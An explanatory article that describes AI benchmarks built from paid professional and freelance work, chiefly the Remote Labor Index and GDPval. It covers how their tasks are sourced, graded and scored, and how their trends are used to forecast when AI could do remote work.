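# Task suites built from paid professional and freelance work as anchors for AI forecasts

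## What paid-work task suites are and why forecasters use them

A *paid-work task suite* is a set of tasks, taken from paid work or modelled on it, for testing AI systems. Since 2024, several research groups have tested AI on such tasks, including jobs that freelancers sold to clients, spreadsheets and contracts of the kind that bankers and lawyers produce, and assignments inside a simulated software company. Forecasters follow the scores because many of the events whose timing they try to predict involve work, such as the arrival of AI that can do most of the jobs people now do at a computer.

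The Remote Labor Index is a task suite that the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, built with the data company Scale AI. In one of its projects, a client has an engagement ring with an emerald-cut stone (rectangular with cropped corners) and wants the same ring with a marquise-cut stone (a long oval with pointed ends). The worker gets a reference photograph and a table of specifications, and must deliver a 3D model of the altered ring and photorealistic pictures of it in rose gold and yellow gold. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* shows the brief next to several AI models' attempts. A professional designer also did the job, and human evaluators compare the AI's files with the designer's.

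*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI with 2,500 questions at the edge of expert knowledge. Some involve ancient Palmyrene script or the syllables of Biblical Hebrew, as Riemer and Peter (2026) mention in *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'*. Another is about how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. The bone sits in the sheet of tendon where a tail muscle attaches, and the answer must be a number.

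Hardly anyone could answer the hummingbird question unaided, whereas the ring is an ordinary commission for a jewellery designer. But the ring is harder to mark. The answer to the hummingbird question is a number, which software can check against the answer key at once. Phan and colleagues asked contributors for short, unambiguous answers and prohibited open-ended questions and subjective interpretations. Those rules would have excluded the ring, because many different rings would be acceptable, and judging one means opening the 3D file and looking at it as the client would.

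Humanity's Last Exam is an *academic benchmark*, meaning a set of questions or problems with checkable answers that researchers write for research rather than take from paid work. Some benchmarks are harder to classify. SWE-bench, which asks models to fix real problems that users reported in open-source software, resembles a job more than an exam, but it counts as academic because its problems come from public code repositories rather than commissions.

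### Three choices in building a suite

The suites differ in where their tasks come from. In *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues describe buying old projects for their suite from freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace for contract work, at an average of $41 each. Most of the projects came with a finished deliverable and the price and hours the freelancer reported. OpenAI's SWE-Lancer also uses sold work. It contains over 1,400 software jobs from Upwork, with payouts totaling $1 million, according to *Can AI Freelancers Compete?* (2025).

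Other suites use tasks written by experts. For *GDPval*, another OpenAI suite, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) recruited professionals from 44 occupations, with 14 years of experience on average, to write tasks based on their own work. *APEX-Agents* (2026) describes a suite from the company Mercor with 480 tasks written by investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers. These tasks take place in 33 "worlds" full of files and applications, which imitate an office. For *TheAgentCompany*, Xu and colleagues (2024) simulated an entire small software firm, with internal websites and data. Language models play the firm's employees, and the AI under test has to deal with them to finish its tasks (*TheMCPCompany*, 2025).

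Tasks taken from paid work have the strongest claim to realism because someone wanted the work enough to pay for it. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, favor the Remote Labor Index for this reason. The index is not a random sample of freelance work, though. Mazeika and colleagues excluded jobs that require conversation with the client or a team, and they left out content writing because AI could already do many such projects. Expert-written tasks have a different bias. Language models helped make the APEX-Agents tasks harder, and Brand and Burnham could not tell how far this moved the tasks from ordinary office work.

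The Remote Labor Index and GDPval both have people compare the AI's deliverable with a professional's, but by slightly different standards. GDPval's graders rank unlabeled deliverables, and the *win-or-tie rate* is the share of comparisons in which they rate the AI's deliverable better than or equal to the expert's. Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index use the professional's deliverable as a reference and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as the commissioned work. The *automation rate* is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's deliverable at least as good as the professional's.

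Software can grade work that it can inspect. SWE-Lancer mostly runs tests on the finished code, and TheAgentCompany uses scripts with several checkpoints that give partial credit for unfinished tasks. APEX-Agents uses a rubric, a list of requirements that an AI judge checks one at a time. The *rubric score* is the share of requirements that a deliverable meets, and it can overstate how many tasks an AI can complete. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026), which runs agents on APEX-Agents, counts a task as passed only if the deliverable meets every requirement, so an AI that met nine out of ten requirements on every task would have an average rubric score of 90% and a pass rate of zero. Mazeika and colleagues tried detailed rubrics in preliminary evaluations but moved away from them because a deliverable, especially in design, could meet every listed requirement and still fall below professional standards.

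Finally, a suite's score depends on what it counts. Counting projects gives a logo the same weight as an architectural plan. Weighting each project by its price seems closer to measuring economic value, but lets a few large jobs dominate. The most expensive of the Remote Labor Index's 240 projects cost $22,500, about 16% of the suite's $143,991 total. GDPval counts comparisons between AI and human deliverables, a measure that can still be used after AI catches up with people. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that they could replace the human deliverable with one from a stronger AI, although the score would then no longer measure AI against human workers.

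| Suite | Where the tasks come from | How output is judged | What the main score counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Sold work, mostly freelance projects from Upwork | People, against a professional's deliverable | Projects (dollars as well) |
| SWE-Lancer | Sold work, software jobs from Upwork | Mostly tests on the code | Dollars and jobs |
| GDPval | Experts in 44 occupations | People, blind, against an expert's deliverable | Comparisons won or tied |
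| APEX-Agents | Bankers, consultants and lawyers | AI judge with a rubric | Tasks passed |
| TheAgentCompany | A simulated software company | Scripts with checkpoints | Tasks completed (partial credit as well) |

### What the AI has to work with

A freelancer who took on the ring would probably send the client a first picture and hear back that the band looks too thick. The AI instead gets the ring as a *one-shot task*, with a single complete brief and no questions to the client, feedback or revisions. The standard prompt for the Remote Labor Index tells the AI, "Do not ask any questions." Brand and Burnham found the same arrangement in GDPval and APEX-Agents. Patwardhan and colleagues list it as a limitation of their suite, since in real work it often takes effort to find out what the task is. TheAgentCompany comes closest to an exception because it includes simulated colleagues.

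One-shot briefs make the work easier for an AI because it doesn't have to find out what the client wants, but harder because it doesn't get the corrections that would fix many human first drafts. The scores alone don't show which effect is larger.

The result also depends on the model's setup. A language model by itself only produces text or other output, so it cannot open a 3D program. The *scaffold* is the software that gives the model tools, files, a computer and a procedure for working, and people usually call the model and scaffold together an agent. *Elicitation* is the effort testers make, through scaffold, time and budget, to get the model's best performance. If they make too little effort, the score understates what the model can do.

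The Remote Labor Index shows how much a testing setup can change. In the first round of tests, according to Brand and Burnham, models had one hour per project and computers with little of the relevant software. The Center for AI Safety now allows up to 24 hours, supplies more than 30 professional applications, and adds a second agent that criticises the deliverable until it approves the work or the budget runs out. The new setup better measures what current models can do, but the rise from early to recent scores reflects both better models and better testing. A forecaster who attributes the whole rise to better models will overstate how fast they are improving.

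### From a score to a date

A *forecasting anchor* is a measured quantity whose current level and trend a forecaster uses to estimate when a future event, the *milestone*, will happen. The milestone might be AI that can do most remote work or AI that can replace the best AI researchers, and the two may arrive at different times.

To use an anchor, a forecaster chooses a quantity, extends its trend, and states which level of it would correspond to the milestone. In an invented example, the quantity is the share of a suite's tasks that the best AI passes, which was 20% a year ago and is 40% today. A straight line through those two figures rises by 20 percentage points a year. A forecaster who thinks the milestone corresponds to 80% would therefore expect it in 2 years, and one who thinks it corresponds to 95% would expect it in 2.75 years. A straight line eventually fails because the share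 cannot exceed 100%, and forecasters often prefer an S-shaped curve for success rates. Such a curve through the same two figures reaches 80% sooner, after about 1.8 years, and 95% later, after about 3.4 years.

In this example the level matters more than the curve, but no measurement provides it, so forecasters have to argue for it from how the tasks in the suite relate to the work outside it. Mazeika and colleagues grant that an AI with a perfect automation rate might still do worse than people at the kinds of remote work the suite leaves out. A forecaster may reasonably answer that an AI able to do everything in the suite would probably manage much of the rest as well, but this is a judgement about generalisation, and people differ on it.

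Much of the appeal of paid-work suites is that their scores are easier to translate into claims about work. No obvious score on an exam about hummingbird bones and Hebrew syllables would correspond to AI doing most remote work, and Phan and colleagues did not offer one. They wrote that high accuracy on their exam would show expert-level performance on closed questions, but would not by itself suggest "autonomous research capabilities" or artificial general intelligence. Projects that people have sold come with prices and hours, so a forecaster can at least start from a statement about work, such as "AI can complete half of the projects at a quality a client would accept."

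Trends in exam scores are also hard to extrapolate. Phan and colleagues observe that models have often gone from near zero to near perfect on a benchmark within a short time. Once scores are close to the ceiling, they can't track further progress, even if the milestone being forecast is still far off. Low starting scores can mislead too. Humanity's Last Exam included only questions that several leading models had answered incorrectly, so its low opening scores were partly a result of that filter, as Phan and colleagues acknowledge.

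Paid-work task suites are meant to show that AI can do a kind of work before economic statistics reflect it. Patwardhan and colleagues argue that the usual indicators, such as adoption rates, usage patterns and GDP growth attributed to AI, lag behind capability. Electricity, airplanes and computers took years or even decades to spread from invention to the whole economy, because rules, habits and procedures had to change first. The suites leave out everything that slows adoption, so a date forecast from them is for when AI can do the work, and the effect on employment may follow much later.

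Even people who find the suites useful disagree about how much to infer from them. The Center for AI Safety says that the trend on the Remote Labor Index "directly captures how quickly the automation of remote work is advancing". That seems too strong, because the suite excludes some categories of work and the scaffolds changed along the way. Brand and Burnham expect scores to rise with AI's real usefulness, but more with its usefulness as an assistant on isolated tasks than as a replacement for whole jobs.

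Using these suites as anchors raises the questions of why AI systems score far lower on some of them than on academic benchmarks, and whether extending their trends gives later forecast dates than other anchors do.

The gap between paid-work suites and academic benchmarks exists only for some suites. In February 2026, according to Brand and Burnham, the top score was 4% on the Remote Labor Index and 74% on GDPval. Newer models have since raised the Remote Labor Index score. Both suites use paid work, and in both, people compare the AI's deliverable with a professional's, so resemblance to paid work cannot by itself explain the low scores on the Remote Labor Index. Possible explanations include differences in the kind of file the worker must produce, the length of the job, the standard the judges apply, and the tools the scaffold provides.

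A low score on a paid-work suite does not by itself imply a late forecast date. The date depends on how far scores still have to rise and how fast they are rising, and scores that start near zero may rise quickly once models begin to finish whole projects. The obvious comparison is with forecasts based on the *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Comparing dates from the two anchors is fair only if both refer to the same milestone and each forecaster has said what level would count as reaching it. Completing half of all freelance projects is a different achievement from having a 50% chance of completing a month-long software task, and an AI could reach either one first.

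## The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index measures the share of 240 projects that an AI can complete, so the meaning of a score depends on how those projects were chosen. Mazeika and colleagues started from Upwork's list of 64 categories of work and removed those they couldn't test in a standard way. These included content writing, work that involves a client or a team, local photography (which requires someone on site), and search engine optimization (raising a website's position in search results, which takes time to show an effect). They also excluded desktop applications and back-end development (programming the parts of a website that run on a server) because evaluators had to be able to view every deliverable in a web browser. They removed most legal categories because the documents contain personal information.

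The researchers then posted a job on Upwork for each of the 43 remaining categories and hired 358 freelancers to send in samples of past work. The freelancers averaged 2,341 hours and $23,364 in earnings on the platform. They supplied copies of 550 finished projects for $15 to $200 each. The original clients had usually paid much more.

Each project in the index consists of a brief, a folder of input files and the deliverable that the professional made. Over several rounds of cleaning the freelancers' files, the researchers asked for missing materials, blurred clients' faces, replaced company names and logos with invented ones, and arranged every brief under the same three headings while staying close to the client's wording. They removed projects that nobody could complete from the brief and files alone, and projects in formats that their viewing software could not display. This left 240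 projects from 23 of the 64 categories. Around 200 came from the freelancers on Upwork. The rest were mostly digital work that the researchers found online and used with the creators' permission, plus a few commissions for unusual kinds of work.

The researchers published ten of the 240 projects and keep the other 230 private so that developers cannot train models on them. They say they score models on the private 230, but the published percentages correspond to whole numbers of projects out of 240. The top score at launch, 2.5%, is 6 out of 240, and no whole number out of 230 rounds to 2.5%.

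One apartment project shows how much work some of these jobs involve. The client supplies a scanned official floor plan, photographs and some measurements. The worker must produce three bathroom designs, with at least three pictures of each and the underlying 3D model, and six furniture layouts for the whole apartment. For one layout, the client also wants plans of the lighting, electrical outlets, floor finishes and toilet installation. The furniture plans must be in feet and inches, although the scanned plan is in metres.

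The average project took the professional 28.9 hours and cost $632.60. A few large jobs, including one of 450 hours, raise both averages, and the median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. The freelancers reported these figures themselves and often rounded them. Some gave the price they would charge to make the work again instead of a price that a client had paid. About 5% of the projects have no price and 16% have no time. The prices are not adjusted for inflation, and since most of the projects with known dates are up to five years old, the work would probably cost somewhat more today.

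To check how typical the projects are, Mazeika and colleagues compared them with 275 completed jobs from a random sample of 60 Upwork freelancers and found about the same average length. The mix of work is less typical, leaning towards design, video, audio and 3D modelling. The researchers defend this by pointing out that software, research and writing make up a small part of Upwork's categories. But their comparison counts each category once, however many jobs it contains, and they acknowledge that Upwork's actual jobs lean more towards software. AI agents were strongest at software and writing in 2025, so an index with Upwork's real mix of jobs would probably have produced higher scores from the start.

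### Would a client accept it?

Evaluators open the brief, the input files and both deliverables in a viewer that displays dozens of file types. Unlike the graders for GDPval, they know which deliverable is the professional's. They then give the AI's deliverable one of three marks:

1. It does not satisfy the brief as well as the professional's deliverable, or its quality is so much lower that a reasonable client would not accept it.
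2. It satisfies the brief as well as the professional's deliverable, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. It meets the standard for a 2 and is also better overall than the professional's deliverable.

The automation rate is the percentage of projects with a mark of 2 or 3. Three people evaluate each deliverable independently, and the majority decides.

Evaluators are trained to forgive small flaws or unimportant omissions in the AI's work if the professional's own work has the same ones. They have at most 20 minutes per project, and can stop as soon as they find a flaw that makes the deliverable unusable. They took 11.4 minutes on average, which the researchers attribute to glaring errors in the AI's work.

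Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time. This is weaker evidence of reliable grading than it sounds, because when nearly every deliverable fails, evaluators will nearly always agree even if they barely look. Two evaluators who each passed 3% of the deliverables at random would agree about 94% of the time. The figure therefore doesn't measure how well evaluators agree on deliverables that are almost good enough, which become more common as AI improves. The researchers expect agreement to fall for this sort of reason, and suggest more experienced evaluators and longer evaluations as a remedy.

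The researchers' own audits are more convincing. They rechecked every deliverable that the evaluators had passed, which was feasible because there were few. Two of them also re-evaluated a random sample of 50 deliverables, looking for good work that evaluators had wrongly rejected, and found none. With a sample that small, the true error rate could still be as high as 5.8% (at 95% confidence), more than twice the top score at launch.

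### Elo, dollars earned and autoflation

The automation rate is of little use for comparing AIs that fail almost every project. When the index launched, Manus, an agent from the company Butterfly Effect, had the highest rate at 2.5%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest at 0.8%, a difference of four projects.

For this reason the researchers also compute an *Elo score*, a type of rating from chess. Evaluators compare two AIs' deliverables for the same project and decide which is closer to something a client would accept. If both are already acceptable, they decide which is better overall. The researchers use many such comparisons to estimate a rating for each AI, on a scale where a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning a comparison. They set the human professionals' rating at 1,000. Manus had 509 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had 411, which means evaluators would prefer Manus's deliverable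 about 64% of the time. Failed projects also count towards the rating, so it can show progress before the automation rate rises. However, these judgements are harder. Evaluators agreed on 56.9% of the comparisons, against 33% by chance, though they rarely picked opposite winners.

*Dollars earned* is the total that professionals charged for the projects an AI completes. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects but earned $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or about 1.2%, so the projects it completed were cheaper than average. Two AIs with the same automation rate can earn different amounts. Grok 4, from xAI, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, from Anthropic, both scored 2.1%, but Grok 4 earned $858 and Sonnet 4.5 earned $1,280.

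*Autoflation* is the percentage by which the cost of the whole set of projects falls if someone always uses the cheapest method that works, whether a person or an AI. For each project, let H be the professional's price and let A₁, A₂ and so on be what it costs to run each AI on the project. If an AI fails the project, its cost counts as infinite, so that it can never be the cheapest. Then, summing over all projects:

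autoflation = 1 − Σ min(H, A₁, A₂, …) / Σ H

Here is an invented example with three projects and two AIs.

| Project | Professional's price | Cost of AI 1 | Cost of AI 2 | Cheapest method that works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logo | $100 | $2 | $5 | $2 |
| Dashboard | $200 | Fails | $10 | $10 |
| Animation | $700 | Fails | Fails | $700 |
| Total | $1,000 | | | $712 |

The cost of the set falls from $1,000 to $712, so autoflation is 28.8%. AI 2 completes two of the three projects, an automation rate of 67%, and earns $300 out of $1,000. All three numbers correctly describe the same results, and a headline could use any of them. Scale Labs' public leaderboard, the *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, adds another measure, cost savings, which averages the percentage saved on each project. AI 2 saves 95% on the logo, 95% on the dashboard and nothing on the animation, so its cost savings would be 63%.

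Autoflation leaves out what a real client would spend on failed AI attempts and on checking the AI's work. When an AI fails a project, the formula counts only the professional's cost. Leaving out failed attempts hardly mattered at launch, when an attempt cost $2.34 on average. It matters more now, because the Center for AI Safety has since set a budget of $150 per project for one of the newer models, and the median project in the index cost $200 when a person did it.

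### Scores since October 2025

The table lists the main scores in order of publication. The number of projects follows from the percentages.

| Published | AI system | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| Before July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
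| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

Anthropic makes the Claude models and OpenAI makes the GPT models. The score for Fable 5.2 comes from a comparison table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which marks it as a result at high effort, a setting that lets the model do more work on each task. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026), a commentary for business leaders, gives the scores for Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra from the same comparison and dates it to November 9. Fable 5.2 scored about twice as high as its closest competitors, as Fable 5 had in July.

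When the index came out, Scale AI concluded that the data did not support the fear of imminent, widespread automation. That was fair for the agents of 2025 but a poor basis for forecasting the next year. Thirteen months later, the best model completed more than sixteen times as many of the same projects as the best model at release.

Some older reports, including Clark's newsletter *Import AI 464* (2026), give Fable 5's score as 16.1%, which corresponds to 35 successes out of 218 projects. As The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains, evaluators had judged only 218 of the 240 projects when the US government restricted access to the model. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and later restored it. Had Fable 5 failed all 22 missing projects, its score would have been 14.6%, still well above the other models'. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese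 news report, the missing projects came evenly from different fields and levels of difficulty, so there was little reason to expect a very different result on them.

The Center for AI Safety now gives Fable 5's score as 15.8%, or 38 of 240 projects. If the evaluators finished the remaining 22 projects without changing earlier judgements, Fable 5 succeeded on 3 of them.

Scale Labs gives no confidence intervals for the automation rate, but treating the 240 projects as a random sample of similar work gives rough 95% ranges of 1% to 5% for Manus at launch, 12% to 21% for Fable 5, and 35% to 48% for Fable 5.2. The order of the AIs at launch is therefore mostly noise, since the agent in first place succeeded on six projects and those in joint second on five. The rise over the following year is far too large to be sampling noise, although part of it comes from better tools, longer time limits and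 bigger budgets.

Publication dates are also only a rough guide to when an AI reached a given level. Manus produced most of its launch deliverables in June 2025, four months before the paper came out. Newer models do not always score higher. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 1.25%, below several older systems and, according to The Decoder, near the bottom of the leaderboard.

### What AI gets wrong and right

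After the first round of tests, Mazeika and colleagues went through the written justifications from roughly 400 evaluations and sorted the problems into four groups. A deliverable can have more than one problem, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Problem | Share of deliverables |
|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% |
| Incomplete work | 35.7% |
| Corrupt, empty or unusable files | 17.6% |
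| Inconsistencies between files | 14.8% |

Some of these failures are crude. A client who wanted an eight-minute video got eight seconds. Some drawings were childlike, made of simple geometric shapes, and a house changed appearance between 3D views. Other work came closer, such as web games that ran properly but had graphics well below a professional standard. Mazeika and colleagues trace many of the failures to agents' inability to check their own work, especially when checking means looking at a building from several angles or playing a game.

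The engagement ring from the introduction shows how the failures have changed. Scale AI reported that in the first round, an agent ignored the client's file and submitted two mismatched AI-generated pictures of new rings. By July 2026, Fable 5 could produce a 3D model and pictures of a recognisable marquise ring. The Center for AI Safety judged it much better than earlier attempts but still unprofessional, because the prongs that hold the stone were crudely rounded. Newer models also made smoother animations for a tree-care company's advertisement and more accurate floor plans for the apartment. The researchers would not have accepted any of the three examples from Fable 5 as finished work.

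AI's successes in the first round were mostly in audio and images. AI deliverables matched or beat the professionals' on sound effects for a retro video game, on separating a singer's voice from the accompaniment, and on joining voice-overs to opening and closing music. They also did well on logos and advertisements, such as two Halloween-themed Facebook ads in which Manus combined the client's recipe photographs with text about a sale. AI also succeeded at writing reports, collecting data from websites and coding interactive charts. In the July results, AI was no less successful on projects that took professionals longer.

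Scale AI inferred from this that agents are good at creating things from scratch and bad at complex editing or following a precise brief with many steps. The ring fits that description, but some of the successes don't. Separating a voice from its accompaniment and joining a voice-over to music are both edits of existing files. The explanation from Mazeika and colleagues seems to fit better. They found that AI succeeded where the work was mainly text processing or image creation, at which current models were more skilled, and failed where it had to inspect complicated visual or interactive work.

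These lists describe agents that completed at most 6 of the 240 projects. Fable 5.2 completed 99, so its successes probably extend well beyond sound effects and advertisements, and the proportions of the different failures have probably changed too.

### The attempt to replace human evaluators

Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to test whether it could replace human evaluators. The judge, an agent based on one of the strongest models, inspected the AI's and the human professional's deliverables in real applications and decided whether a client would accept the AI's. The researchers calibrated it on four older systems (Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Manus 1.6 Max) by adjusting a single threshold until it passed about the same share of their deliverables as human evaluators had, 3.3%.

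They then used the judge, with the same threshold, on two newer models that had played no part in the calibration.

| Model | Human evaluators | AI judge | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older systems (calibration) | 3.3% | About 3% | About 1× |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | About 2.9× |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | About 2.3× |

The judge passed 43 of GPT-5.5's deliverables and human evaluators passed 15, so at least 28 of the judge's passes were wrong by the human standard. An error like this would seriously mislead a forecaster. The two newer models did 1.9 to 2.5 times as well as the older systems according to the human evaluators, but more than five times as well according to the judge.

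The judge was much better at ranking models. Its ranking was close to the human evaluators', with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would mean identical rankings). The researchers therefore consider it useful for tracking relative progress, but not for measuring how much work AI can do.

Their explanation for the failure is that judging these deliverables takes the same skills as making them. A good evaluator has to open a 3D file in the right program, operate the program competently and look at the object the way a client would, and agents are still weak at this. For example, an evaluator who looked only at the bathroom picture from GPT-5.5's work on the apartment would have missed that the 3D model was malformed and had no surface textures. The picture looked good, but it came from an image generator.

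The calibration method may also have contributed. A judge can match the total share of passes without passing the right deliverables. A judge that rewarded attractive pictures could reach 3% on the older systems because few of their deliverables looked attractive, and would then overrate a newer model whose pictures had improved faster than the underlying work.

The scaffold's critic agent may also explain the judge's overestimate, a possibility the researchers do not discuss. In the July round, the critic had reviewed each deliverable before the judge saw it. If the older systems' deliverables had not gone through the same process, the judge was comparing unrevised work with work that another AI had already approved. The critic and the judge probably miss some of the same faults, so the revisions would tend to remove the faults that the judge notices and leave the ones it misses. A simple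 test would be to run the same model with and without the critic and see whether the judge's overestimate is smaller without it.

A judge built on a newer model may well do better, since agents have become better at using computers. But the July experiment worked perfectly on the systems used for calibration and failed on the next generation, so each new generation would need a fresh check against human evaluators. That would bring back much of the expense the judge was meant to avoid. Scale Labs says the time and cost of manual evaluation limit how often it can test new agents, which is one reason the index has so few data points for forecasters to fit a trend to.

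## GDPval

OpenAI built GDPval by starting with the American economy and working down to single tasks, whereas the Remote Labor Index collected jobs that freelancers had sold. Patwardhan and colleagues took the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of US GDP in the second quarter of 2024, among them manufacturing, health care and government. In each sector they picked the five mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages, except in retail trade, where the list in *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) has only four. The suite therefore covers 44 occupations, whose workers earn about $3 trillion a year in total.

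GDPval used O*NET, a US Department of Labor database of the tasks that make up each occupation, to find mostly digital occupations. OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled each task as digital or not, and an occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, weighted by relevance, importance and frequency. Registered nurses and shipping clerks qualified along with software developers and lawyers, which suggests a broad definition of digital work. The nursing tasks in GDPval cover documents such as care plans and exclude bedside care.

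The full suite has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation. OpenAI published five tasks per occupation, 220 in total, and the scores in the paper come from those. Because every occupation has the same number of tasks, concierges count as much as software developers, whose total wages are far larger. GDPval therefore doesn't estimate the share of GDP that AI could produce.

### How experts write and price a task

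About one in ten applicants passed the selection process, which included a video interview and a background check. Each selected expert writes a request, attaches any files a worker would need, and makes the deliverable. In one task, which Patwardhan and colleagues show in full, the worker is a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii that lets incoming members stay on the property while they buy or build a home. The concierge must write the official procedure for booking those stays, using one document that lists the steps and another with screenshots. The PDF must carry the club's branding and be easy for the rest of the team to follow.

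OpenAI's models screen each draft for problems such as missing files or a task that looks like five minutes' work, but the expert who wrote it decides whether to act on the comments. At least three people then review the draft, with an average of five. A generalist checks that it meets the project's requirements. Someone from the same occupation checks that the task is typical and that a colleague could do it with the material supplied. A third reviewer sends it back to the writer until it is good enough.

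GDPval prices a task by multiplying the hours it takes by the occupation's median hourly wage. The task's writer estimates the hours, and reviewers check the estimate. The median public task takes 5 hours and is worth $175, compared with 11.5 hours and $200 for the median project in the Remote Labor Index. The longest task in the full suite takes 605 hours. The average time for the public tasks is less certain, because the paper gives 9.5 hours in one place and 404 minutes (6.7 hours) in another.

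The experts modelled these tasks on their own work, and OpenAI describes each deliverable as either real work or something similar made for the suite. Nobody bought the tasks, so their dollar values are estimates of what the labour would cost, whereas most prices in the Remote Labor Index came from a sale. The experts had strong résumés, so a median wage probably understates what their time costs. They left out some kinds of work that would be hard to share or reproduce, including anything that depends on personal data, proprietary software or conversations with other people.

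### Nine grades for each task

Graders work in the same occupation as the task's writer. They check the unlabeled deliverables against the request and the reference files, and explain their rankings in writing. Each comparison takes over an hour on average, while grading a project in the Remote Labor Index takes about 11 minutes.

The grading is not perfectly blind. Researchers removed model names from the filenames but left the content alone, so graders may have recognised some of the AI deliverables by their style. OpenAI's models used many em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

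In the first round, each AI did every public task three times, and three graders compared each attempt with the expert's deliverable. Here are invented grades for the concierge task, where "better" means the grader preferred the AI's version.

| | First grader | Second grader | Third grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | Better | Worse | Worse |
| Second attempt | Better | As good | Worse |
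| Third attempt | Worse | Better | Worse |

The AI wins three comparisons, ties one and loses five, so its win-or-tie rate on this task is 4 out of 9, or 44%. The headline rate is the share of wins and ties across all tasks. The 220 tasks give 1,980 comparisons, and Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied about 940 of them, for a score of 47.6%.

The headline rate doesn't show how the wins are spread across tasks. Suppose a suite had only three tasks, and an AI won or tied 9 of 9 comparisons on one, 4 of 9 on another and none on the third. Its rate would be 13 out of 27, or 48%. An AI that won or tied 4, 4 and 5 would have the same rate. An employer could give the first AI one kind of task without checking its work, but would have to check everything the second one did. Patwardhan and colleagues describe Claude Opus 4.1 as matching or beating experts in just under half the tasks, but strictly speaking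 it did so in just under half the comparisons.

Graders often disagree. GDPval scores a win for the AI as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and measures agreement between two graders as 1 minus the difference between their scores. Agreement is therefore 1 if they give the same grade, 0.5 if only one of them calls a tie, and 0 if they pick opposite winners. Average agreement between human graders was 71%, which is modest for experts judging work in their own field, since two people who chose winners by tossing coins would agree 50% of the time. Agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work is easy to tell from a professional's, so it may fall as AI improves.

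Disagreement among graders affects the overall score less than the result of any single task, because errors in both directions partly cancel over hundreds of comparisons. But they don't cancel completely when an AI is far ahead. Even an excellent AI will lose some comparisons if graders sometimes pick the worse deliverable or have different tastes, so the highest score an AI could realistically reach is probably below 100%, by an unknown amount.

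Human grading is also expensive. At over an hour each, 1,980 comparisons take about 2,000 hours of expert time, which would cost about $80,000 per model at OpenAI's minimum rate of $40 an hour. The researchers therefore trained an automated grader, built on GPT-5, which compares two deliverables with the help of a rubric. It agreed with human graders 66% of the time, 5 points less often than they agreed with each other. If chance agreement is 50%, its agreement above chance was about a quarter lower than theirs. It agreed least with people about the stronger OpenAI models, perhaps because models tend to favor their own work. It also couldn't reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, some of which needed internet access. OpenAI offers it to other researchers as an experiment and does not treat it as a replacement for experts.

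### Scores since September 2025

GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in spring 2024, won or tied about 12.5% of comparisons. By September 2025, GPT-5 had reached 39%, and Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest score. The table also includes later results and separates wins from ties where OpenAI or the press has reported both.

| Published | AI system | Wins or ties | Wins | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | GPT-5 | 38.8% | 35.5% | 3.3% |
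| September 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 47.6% | – | – |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | 70.9% | 49.8% | 21.1% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 60.0% | 14.1% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 83.0% | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| April 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% | – | – |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% | – | – |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | – | – |

The December scores come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025), and the March score from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.4*. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4 Thinking and Pro combining coding, reasoning and computer use* gives the share of outright wins for GPT-5.4. The latest official scores, from April, are in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026).

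An AI that equals the experts would have a win-or-tie rate above 50%, because each tie counts for both sides. If 21% of comparisons are ties, two equally good workers would each win 39.5% and have a win-or-tie rate of about 60.5%. GPT-5.2 Thinking was above that level at 70.9%, with 49.8% wins and 29.1% losses. When graders had to choose a winner, it won 61.0% of the time, and GPT-5.2 Pro won 67.6%.

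Ties also change the apparent speed of progress. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 Thinking, the headline rate rose by 32 points, and more than half of that rise came from ties. From GPT-5.2 Thinking to GPT-5.4, it rose by only 12 points, while outright wins rose by 21. Progress therefore seems to be slowing by the headline rate, even though wins are rising faster. There are too few data points to be confident in either trend, especially as GPT-5.4 also ran at a higher effort setting than GPT-5.2. In the original experiments, more reasoning effort raised GPT-5's score by up to 6 points.

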